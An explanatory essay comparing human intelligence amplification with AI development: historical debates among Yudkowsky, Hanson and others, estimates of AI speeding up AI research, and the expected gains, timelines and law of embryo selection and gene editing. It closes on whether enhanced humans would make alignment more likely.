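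Businesses that are slow to adopt superintelligence would delay its effects on the economy, but not necessarily its development. A laboratory with enough money can use a new system to build the next one without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The need for experiments is a more serious obstacle because it affects the laboratory too.

### Two stages or one?

If each gain in intelligence involves a delay that greater intelligence can't shorten, ability can still grow very large, but it can't become infinite by any particular date. For example, if every gain takes at least a week, a thousand gains take at least a thousand weeks, and an infinite number would never be completed.

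As an extreme example, suppose an enhancement works only if it begins in infancy, and people spend 20 years growing up before they can improve the method for the next generation. If each generation is 10% more able than the last, ability doubles in about 145 years. If each generation is twice as able as the last, ability increases 32-fold in a century. That would be extraordinary, but people would have decades to anticipate it.

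In September 1998 Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for expecting the singularity to come from AI. Finney had pointed out that the singularity in one of Vinge's novels seemed to come from people who merged their minds. Yudkowsky answered that amplification was "a two-stage cycle", in which intelligence improves technology and the technology then improves intelligence. He thought this led to a relatively slow takeoff, which was great for stories. A pure AI, he said, had a "one-step-cycle" because it could improve itself directly.

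Less than two years after announcing his guide to neurosurgery, he applied this argument to his own surgical proposal and expected a machine to reach the Singularity before enhanced humans did. His methods needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. A few of his Specialists might help write the last lines of code for an AI, he wrote, but "we will not actually be the Singularity".

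Yudkowsky's argument is strong against surgery, but weaker against Clemmensen's human-computer teams. A team can install a better tool the day it is ready, without waiting for a child to grow up, although people still need time to learn it. Improving AI also takes more than one stage in practice. Developers today train a new model rather than having the old one simply edit itself. Training can take months and needs a great many chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Still, AI's cycle of months is far shorter than surgery's cycle of decades.

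Vinge, who joined the September discussion, agreed that amplification might develop slowly but thought it could become explosive once it worked. He considered two other outcomes more likely. Computing spread across many small devices might cause a very sudden takeoff, or there might be no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software.

### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

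Hanson did not name the self-augmenting groups he had in mind in 1996, but he discussed one in detail in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence. He began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps its best improvements secret and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

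He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closer to trying it than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart planned to use better computer tools to develop still better ones, though he never suggested that his team would take over the world. He understood what those tools would look like long before most people, and he led a skilled team for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

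The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that the tools had not made its members radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped them much. Most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Sandberg had similarly argued ten years earlier that a small group would not have enough knowledge and skill.

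Hanson also listed conditions that stop one competitor from getting far ahead. Rivals can copy leaked information, shared standards make copying easier, and a company that buys parts from others has to share its gains with them. He thought information had become much harder to keep secret by the time of farming and industry, and that this helped explain why those changes were less one-sided than the origin of life. If he was right, a team could cause a spike only if it had a very good technique and could keep it secret.

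Yudkowsky accepted most of the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this was an important reason why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea and did not see why AI would build on its own gains any better than a team of people with tools.

Suppose a programmer spends a fifth of the day typing, filing and looking things up, and the rest thinking about the program. A tool that eliminates the typing, filing and searching makes the programmer 1.25 times as fast. Improving the tool further adds nothing, because only the thinking remains. Engelbart wanted his tools to help with thinking too, but his team still did most of it in their heads. Their experience is therefore good evidence that tools of this kind don't lead to faster and faster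 improvement, but weak evidence about machines that can do the thinking.

The test is also incomplete, because the project ended early. Karabeg (2014) reports in *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution* that Engelbart felt at the end of his life that people had understood and put into practice only "3.6%" of his vision. But a team whose tools had made it many times more productive would probably have found it easier to keep its funding. The mouse and hypertext later spread through many companies and eventually to billions of people, which looks like a swell, although it took several decades.

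### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is now much closer to meeting Finney's condition that computers should do a large share of the thinking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR's main estimate, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, is that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

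Other reasonable choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduces the figure to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

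METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on Sandberg's argument, and it is also one that outsiders can't check properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its investigators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include the analysis of various bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself repeatedly.)

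Some forecasters have changed their minds because of these results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI makes AI research faster and faster. They now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows progress, during 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

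If METR is right, help from AI has sped up AI research more than the field's growing difficulty has slowed it. That is evidence against Hanson's expectation, at least in this field and for now. But a doubling of the pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because a big improvement in tools could raise the pace just once. Only further acceleration would show that each gain was making the next one come sooner.

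#### Where the acceleration is weaker

In METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured "time horizons", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's January estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

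Models do less well at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can train models intensively in these subjects because a computer can check the answers. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

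Everyday research may be harder for AI than any of these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning that the best models complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which work out to about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

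Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the horizons look too short, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Naam discusses both objections. A short horizon could also still allow a large speed-up, because a researcher who hands over hundreds of 12-minute tasks may save a lot of time if they can quickly tell which ones failed. But the researcher still has to divide up the work and check it.

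This leaves the kind of constraint Sandberg expected. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for programming and two for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does all the programming instantly, the project takes two weeks, so it is five times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from better or faster decisions, whether the people make them or the AI does.

The loop at these companies already resembles Clemmensen's human-computer team, especially since he focused on quickly adding computer capacity to the team. But the loop involves whole companies instead of one person or a few, and it has been running for months instead of days. It also improves only the computer's half of the team. Anthropic's researchers may get twice as much done as a year ago, but nothing in METR's findings suggests that their native intelligence has changed.

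## How much could genetic methods add, and would they come in time?

Many of those who still want to raise native intelligence now look to genes instead of drugs or implants.

Genetic methods have the same attraction Hal Finney saw in cloning in 1997, which is that nobody has to understand intelligence to copy it. Thousands of small differences in DNA, called variants, each raise or lower intelligence by a tiny amount, and everyone carries some of both kinds. Geneticists can estimate which variants tend to go with higher scores by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

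In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) describes genetic methods as copying nature's work. Most of the genetic variants involved are already present in millions of healthy people, whereas a new drug or electrode has unknown drawbacks. Algernon's Law is also less of an obstacle here, because people can select for intelligence much more strongly than evolution did.

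### Choosing among embryos

The simplest genetic method is embryo selection. Couples who have in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. The clinic takes a few cells from each, and a laboratory reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the embryo's genetic variants, weighting each by the strength of its link to the trait. The parents use the scores to choose which embryo to implant. The method doesn't alter any DNA, so the child is one the couple could have had anyway.

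The expected gain in IQ follows from three steps:

1. Suppose a score predicts a share *R*² of the variance in IQ across the population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 15√*R*².
2. Embryos from one couple have, on average, half the genetic variance of the population, because they all get their DNA from the same two people. Their predictions therefore have a standard deviation of 15√(*R*²/2).
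3. The best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, *c*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean. For five draws *c* is about 1.16, and for ten it is about 1.54.

Putting these together,

expected gain = *c*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

With ten embryos and a score that predicts 5% of the variance, the gain over a randomly chosen embryo is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. Doubling the variance predicted to 10% raises the gain only to about 5.2 points, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance predicted.

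| Embryos | *R*² = 0.05 | *R*² = 0.10 | *R*² = 0.20 | *R*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

The bottom row is out of reach for now, since a typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable embryos.

The formula assumes that the effects of the variants simply add up and that the top embryo becomes a baby. That embryo may fail to implant, and the parents then have to use the next-best one. The formula also assumes that people don't tend to choose partners of similar intelligence. To the extent that they do, and the similarity is genetic, their embryos differ less and selection gains less.

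#### Strangers and siblings

A more serious problem is that a score may predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Suppose a variant is common in a region with good schools. People who carry it will do better on tests, so the score will count it as helpful, but the variant can't make one child cleverer than a sibling who went to the same school. Parents' genes can distort the score in a similar way. If a variant makes parents read to their children more, every child in the family benefits, including those who did not inherit it.

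Several studies have tried to separate a variant's effect on the child who carries it from its association with the family around the child. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev notes that the two were negatively correlated for many behavioural traits, including IQ. He doubts that the variants really have opposite effects in parents and children, and suspects some confounding that geneticists don't yet understand.

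### Eleven points, three points or six?

The first well-known estimate, in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), was high. Selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table of gains for different numbers of embryos. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, which is equivalent to setting *R*² to 0.5 in the formula. No existing score could predict close to half of the variance in IQ, so the estimate applied to a future technology. Even so, they expected the impact of embryo selection alone over the next 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

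Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing score. They paired 919 young Greek men at random and used their DNA to simulate embryos for each pair. The score predicted 4.3% of the variance in the men's test results. The best of ten simulated embryos gained about 3 points, and the best of five about 2.5.

They also calculated how uncertain the gain would be for any one family. They assumed that a better score would predict 15% of the variance in IQ, and that the score and the parents' own IQs together would capture everything heritable. A child chosen from ten embryos of average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125. About one in four such children would still have an IQ below 100.

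The scores have improved since then, but estimates of the maximum gain vary. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen (2016) put it at about 9 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos, assuming that common variants explain about a third of the variance in IQ. Gusev's estimate is about 6 points, based on sibling studies that suggest these variants explain at most 14% of the variance within families.

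In 2025 an American company, Herasight, said that it could already do that well with half as many embryos. Alexander (2025), in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, reports its estimate of six extra points from five embryos. (Alexander declares a conflict of interest concerning the company.)

Much of the apparent conflict with Gusev comes from noisy tests. Among siblings, Herasight's score has a correlation of about 0.36 with results on a 13-question test that takes a few minutes, and the same person's result on such a test can vary noticeably from day to day. With that correlation, the formula gives a gain of 4.4 points from five embryos. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation with underlying ability to about 0.45 and the gain to 5.5 points, close to the company's claim.

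The correction is standard, and it makes sense here because parents care more about ability than about the result of a very short test. Gusev's ceiling doesn't include the correction. But Herasight keeps secret exactly how it calculates its score, so outsiders can't reproduce and check it. The score also predicts considerably less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data comes from Europeans.

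A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, announced in autumn 2026 that its newest model could find a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, explains that this is the difference between the best and worst embryos in a batch. Predictions usually spread about equally above and below the average, so even by the company's figure the best embryo would be only about 7 points above the average one. Komando cites an outside analysis that estimates the advantage at closer to 5 points.

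| Estimate | Embryos | Gain in IQ points | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | 11.5 | Hypothetical score, *R*² of 0.5 |
| Branwen | 10 | 9 | Ceiling for common variants |
| Karavani and colleagues | 10 | 3 | Score available in 2019 |
| Gusev | 10 | 6 | Ceiling from studies of siblings |
| Herasight, 2025 | 5 | 6 | Company's own score |
| Nucleus, 2026 | Up to 20 | About 5 | Outside analysis of the company's claim |

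All of these figures are predictions. Companies began openly offering predicted IQ scores for embryos only in 2025, so hardly any of the resulting children can be old enough for a reliable test. Estimates of the gain from using existing scores now range from roughly 3 to 7 IQ points, and a family with the usual five embryos should expect a gain in the low to middle part of that range.

### Selecting again and again

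Producing more embryos doesn't help much. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith and a co-author, estimates gains of about 6 IQ points from 10 embryos, 10.5 from 100 and 11.5 from 200. People would have to select more than once to get much larger gains.

Carl Shulman described a way to do this in 2009, now known as iterated embryo selection:

1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and pick the best.
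2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains have built up.

Shulman and Bostrom imagined that each round might take six months or less, since nobody has to wait for a generation to grow up. With a score that predicts 10% of the variance and ten embryos per round, five rounds would add at most about 26 points in two and a half years. The real total would be lower, because each round uses up some of the variation and the repeated shuffling of DNA separates the markers the score relies on from the nearby variants that affect the brain.

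According to the effective altruism wiki entry *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is step 2, which involves growing eggs from stem cells. Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown this way, but the human version is still experimental. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls the technique a priority even for ordinary embryo selection, because it would give parents more embryos to choose from. Repeated selection also risks inbreeding. Avoiding that requires either many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful variants. The final child is also less closely related to the people who raise it, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might put parents off.

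#### Benson-Tilsen's fifty points

Benson-Tilsen's overview compares about a dozen ways to make people much more intelligent and summarizes them in what he calls a "table of made-up numbers". He calls nootropics and brain-computer interfaces "weaksauce". Connecting different parts of the brain with electrodes might do more, but he thinks this would require over a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. He considers simulating a whole brain in a computer too dangerous, because even partial success could amount to a major advance in AI.

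He is most confident in making a baby from a cell with a great many helpful genetic variants. Besides iterated selection, he suggests producing such a cell by editing stem cells, selecting among whole chromosomes, or repeatedly selecting among cells that have gone through meiosis, the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm. He estimates the gain from existing genetic scores, which explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ and so have a correlation with IQ of over a third. If repeated selection can raise a cell's score by ten standard deviations, the expected IQ of the resulting person rises by a third of that, which is 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

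This falls well short of his goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. A 50-point gain would give a child of average parents an IQ of 150, while seven standard deviations above the mean is 205. Better scores and exceptional donors could close some of the gap.

The extrapolation is also doubtful. The data behind these scores comes mostly from people with IQs between 70 and 130, and nobody has lived with a score ten standard deviations above the average. If the variants' effects stop adding up at some point, or if hundreds of drawbacks that are harmless individually add up too, we couldn't tell from the data. Alexander argues that worries about side effects, such as a slightly higher risk of anorexia, make little sense because no parent of a naturally brilliant child regrets the brilliance. This argument is good for a gain of five IQ points within the natural range, but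 much weaker for a gain of fifty.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that knowing which genome to aim for is "already solved well enough", and that making a cell with that genome is probably not very hard. He sees the main bottleneck as the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry marks that an embryo needs for healthy development, and cells that have spent months in a dish may not have them. Researchers don't fully understand which marks are right or how to restore them, and a mistake could produce a seriously ill child.

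### Editing embryos and adult brains

Editing would change variants directly instead of relying on chance to produce a good combination. Branwen pointed out in his abandoned notes *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016) that editing can work on a single embryo, whereas selection needs a batch.

Editing requires more knowledge than embryo selection. Embryos inherit DNA in long stretches, so people can use a genetic score to choose an embryo with a good stretch without knowing which letter in it matters, while an editor has to change the right letter. A large gain would also take many edits. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, gaining 50 points would take 250 edits, all to variants that really affect intelligence.

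In 2023, GeneSmith and a co-author made the bolder proposal of editing genes in the brain cells of living adults, using tiny fat particles or modified viruses to carry the editing molecules. If it worked, adult scientists could benefit, with no wait for children to grow up, and they could consent to the treatment.

The first difficulty is delivering gene editors to a large share of the brain's neurons, which number about 86 billion and sit behind a barrier that keeps out most large molecules. If a virus carries the editors, the immune system may attack it the second time it is given, which makes repeated doses difficult.

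Gene editors also damage DNA. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an unwanted change, about a quarter of the cells would have at least one such change after 300 edits. Most of these changes might do nothing, but some could kill the cell or start a tumour, and a surgeon can't remove the changes afterwards.

Even perfect editing would achieve less in an adult than in an embryo. Many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing, and an adult is past the periods when children learn certain things most easily. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be far more than any drug or implant has achieved, but there is no evidence yet that editing can make an adult more intelligent.

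### What companies sell and what the law allows

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods on sale. In 2021 Genomic Prediction, another American company, announced the first baby chosen with polygenic scores, but it limited its tests to health. Nucleus began predicting IQ from Genomic Prediction's data in 2025, and Herasight followed within weeks. Nucleus charges about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos, and a round of IVF in the United States adds about $15,000. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026) reports that Nucleus also screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

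Doctors' organisations mostly oppose polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in 2026 that clinics should not yet offer the tests to patients. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Alexander finds many of the official statements too vague to be useful. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, makes the better objection that nobody has fully tested such scores in embryos or established their long-term effect on children's health.

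The United States has no specific rules on choosing embryos by polygenic score. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting that it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, but Live Science (2026) reports that loopholes remain. Patients in Britain, for example, have obtained their embryos' raw data and sent it to an American company. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks what the limits should be now that tests reveal more about an embryo than doctors can use.

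The law is much stricter on editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Some companies are preparing anyway. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing ways to repair disease genes. Scientists would have to be able to correct one faulty gene before they could attempt the much larger task of changing hundreds of variants for intelligence.

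### Twenty years to grow up

If a clinic implants a selected embryo this month, the child will be born in the autumn of 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. If they become a researcher and finish a doctorate at 25, that will be in 2052. Better AI could speed up the laboratory work needed for stronger genetic methods, but children would still take just as long to grow up.

| Method | Available | First child turns 20 | First child turns 25 |
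|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Now | 2047 | 2052 |
| Iterated selection or heavy editing, if ready in 10 years | 2036 | 2057 | 2062 |
| The same, if ready in 20 years | 2046 | 2067 | 2072 |

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answers, published that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century. On these forecasts, AI would overtake most professionals at about the time the first selected children were leaving university.

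Other forecasts give much earlier dates. The panel answered before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Eli Lifland and colleagues took that report into account, and they expect AI systems that do research to become more valuable to an AI company than its human researchers during 2027. A child from an embryo implanted today might not be born by then.

If that is even roughly right, no method that starts with an embryo can produce researchers in time to influence how people build advanced AI. Only editing adults' genes could, and scientists would have to solve the delivery problem, show that the edits are safe and complete clinical trials within a few years, which seems very unlikely.

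If the panel's medians are right, children selected now could just about take part, but there would be few of them and the gain would be small. About 2.5% of American babies, or roughly 90,000 a year, come from IVF. Suppose all of their parents selected for IQ and the average gain was 5 points. About 340 of these children would have an IQ above 145, compared with about 120 in an ordinary group of that size. The extra 220 or so would add only about 5% to the roughly 4,900 such people born in the country each year.

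Stronger methods could change those numbers a great deal, but only if advanced AI arrives later. *New Paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, said that if AI matches people in general "sometime this century", iterated selection might be the only form of amplification, apart from brain simulation, strong enough to matter before then. Half of the experts on the 2026 panel gave dates after 2050. Someone who expects such AI in 2070 or 2080 can reasonably think that iterated selection would come in time if researchers get it working by about 2045.

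Benson-Tilsen accepts that "the baby has to grow up" and thinks there is probably enough time. He adds that delaying AI helps only if people can work on a way out of the problem in the meantime, which he thinks amplification offers. The delay would have to be very long. If a worldwide pause began in 2027 and lasted ten years, the oldest children selected after it started would still be in primary school at the end. After thirty years they would be nearly 30, but children from a stronger method that became available in 2036 would be only about 20. The pause would have to last around forty years for that second group to have a decade of research before AI development resumed.

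## Would more intelligent humans make advanced AI safer?

In 1998, in one of the comments on Vinge's singularity that Hanson collected, Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He was questioning part of the case for amplifying humans instead of building thinking machines, whose supporters usually assume that amplified humans would share everyone else's values but machines might not. Bostrom thought people were wrong to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and choose a worthier purpose, because that tendency was at most a quirk of human psychology. A superintelligence might devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one to do that.

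On this view, a machine could be as good a successor as a person, and a better one than an amplified person with bad values. If serious mistakes are easy to avoid, this removes much of the reason to prefer humans. Bostrom said little about how likely such mistakes were, but today's strongest advocates of amplification think that one is very likely.

### From AI first to "back off and augment"

Yudkowsky originally wanted to build advanced AI and make it benevolent, or "Friendly". His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that he thought would achieve this. He explained why he preferred this approach to enhancing humans in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

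His main reason was that he did not expect any method to produce people beyond the present human range soon enough to affect the development of AI. For example, scanning a brain into a computer and upgrading it would require more computing power than a brain has and a detailed understanding of how the brain works, which would already be enough to build an AI. He compared this to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the 747.

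He also doubted that enhanced people would be safe. Small changes in brain chemistry can bring on schizophrenia, and he thought the risk of insanity would grow as people moved further from the brain's natural design. He also thought an evil augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He accepted that a nice human starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply, but warned that "not everything that squishes is your friend". He argued that designers could give an AI safety margins that evolution never gave the brain.

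He wasn't very confident about any of this, and wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found a technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

The futurist Michael Anissimov took a similar position in an interview with Gizmodo (2016). He thought amplified people could perform seemingly impossible intellectual feats, such as inventing things that change the world almost overnight. He also thought they would be much harder to predict and control than AI could be. They might keep an ordinary human morality, or they might feel so alienated from everyone else that they lost their empathy. An AI's programmers, he believed, could make benevolence its entire core of values, leaving no hidden self to rebel.

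Anissimov compared real, flawed humans to an AI that its programmers had got exactly right. Developers have not learned to build that kind of AI. They train their systems instead of designing them by hand, so they can't write in a core of values and be sure it is there.

#### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

By spring 2023 Yudkowsky had publicly reversed his priorities. In March he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI training, but wrote that if he could write the laws freely he might exempt AI trained only for biology and biotechnology. Explaining the exemption in an interview the following month, he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he hoped for "something along the lines of human intelligence enhancement". He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered humans. He has since summed up his message to humanity as "back off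 and augment", rather than back off and solve the problem with a clever theory. Faggella interviewed him about it in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, part of a podcast series on governing AI.

His stated reason is that alignment is too hard for people as they are. The change in how developers build AI probably mattered too, because his 2008 argument relied on someone designing a mind for safety. But he never answered his old objection that enhancement would take too long. Instead, he now wants governments to stop AI so that enhancement has time to work. In 2008 he thought halting a technology usually required "an impossible unanimous strategy", which fails if even one group refuses to cooperate.

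#### What the enhanced people would do

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI with him, argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website. They think alignment is solvable, but that researchers today can't tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. Scientists usually find out they are wrong when an experiment fails, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed experiment with superintelligence would kill everyone.

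Proponents of intelligence amplification hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't, and know how far to trust their own judgment in an unfamiliar field. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Enhanced researchers would similarly need to reach correct theories from little evidence, and then build a superintelligence whose workings they understood instead of growing one by training.

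According to *If Anyone Builds It*, many researchers with enhanced intelligence would need years or decades to make advanced AI safer, and could not win a six-year race against the AI industry. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to shut down the AI companies first. They call enhancement the most promising of several options to try afterwards, but admit that they are not experts in the biology and invite people who dislike the idea to support the shutdown anyway.

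The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that greater intelligence brings self-knowledge. Einstein was brilliant about relativity but spent his last decades on a unified theory that did not work. The evidence on AI tools also suggests that people of equal ability differ a good deal in how accurately they judge that ability. Enhanced researchers might well be better at noticing their own mistakes, but nobody has shown that raising IQ would be enough.

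### Would they solve alignment first?

Enhanced researchers could also help build dangerous AI. Bostrom considered this in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked how enhancement would affect the control problem (how to keep a superintelligence from harming the people who make it).

Bostrom first imagined a change that speeds up everything equally. This would make no difference to safety, because the same events would happen in the same order. Real enhancement would speed up thinking more than other things, such as learning from experience. Engineers can solve many problems by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to control a superintelligence, so they have to rely more on foresight. Bostrom tentatively concluded that enhancement would help. He also thought it might take unusual ability to see that the control problem deserved attention.

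His argument depends on what slows each kind of research. Suppose that solving alignment would take 40 years and building dangerous AI would take 30, and that enhancement immediately makes everyone think twice as fast.

| What enhancement speeds up | Alignment | Dangerous AI | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 years | 30 years | Dangerous AI |
| Everything | 20 | 15 | Dangerous AI |
| Thinking, where 20 of the years for AI are spent waiting for hardware | 20 | 25 | Alignment |
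| Thinking, where 20 of the years for alignment are work that can't be hurried | 30 | 15 | Dangerous AI |

Bostrom's conclusion corresponds to the third row. Computing power matters a great deal for AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, says that faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. Researchers can't get more chips just by being cleverer.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose overview of enhancement methods appeared in 2024, makes a similar case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published under his username, tsvibt (2025). ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) He points out that anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only someone who knows exactly where and how to cut can help. In his view, a good outcome from AI likewise takes far more understanding than a bad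 one, so extra intelligence should most help the people seeking a good outcome.

In January 2026 he published the opposing arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, warning that he doesn't believe all of them. Several support the last row of the table. Researchers who want to make AI more capable can run many experiments, see at once what works, and combine one group's training method with another's network design. Alignment researchers mostly learn why some approach can't work, and each has to absorb those lessons before adding to them. Many fairly clever people would therefore help the AI companies a lot but only slightly help alignment, which would benefit mainly from a few people of extreme ability.

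#### The research that a ban would miss

*HIA and X-risk part 2* also distinguishes "Red" research, which means scaling up proven ideas in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, the search for new ideas, which may need only ordinary computers. Red research is more likely to cause a disaster soon, but inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, while three people working on a theory are harder to find. Enhancement would speed up Blue research most, because Blue research is limited by a shortage of good ideas.

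This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. Their halt would mostly stop Red research, but enhancement would then produce the people most able to make progress without a data centre. If a new idea greatly reduced the computing power that dangerous AI needs, the halt might stop working just as the enhanced researchers were starting their careers. The governments enforcing it would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, or the enhanced people would have to choose not to look for such ideas.

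#### Muehlhauser's preference for a slower world

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, was unenthusiastic about amplification for a different reason. He guessed that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, if they tackled the right problems and nobody was racing to build unfriendly AI. He thought that if they failed, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that these keep improving above an IQ of about 140.

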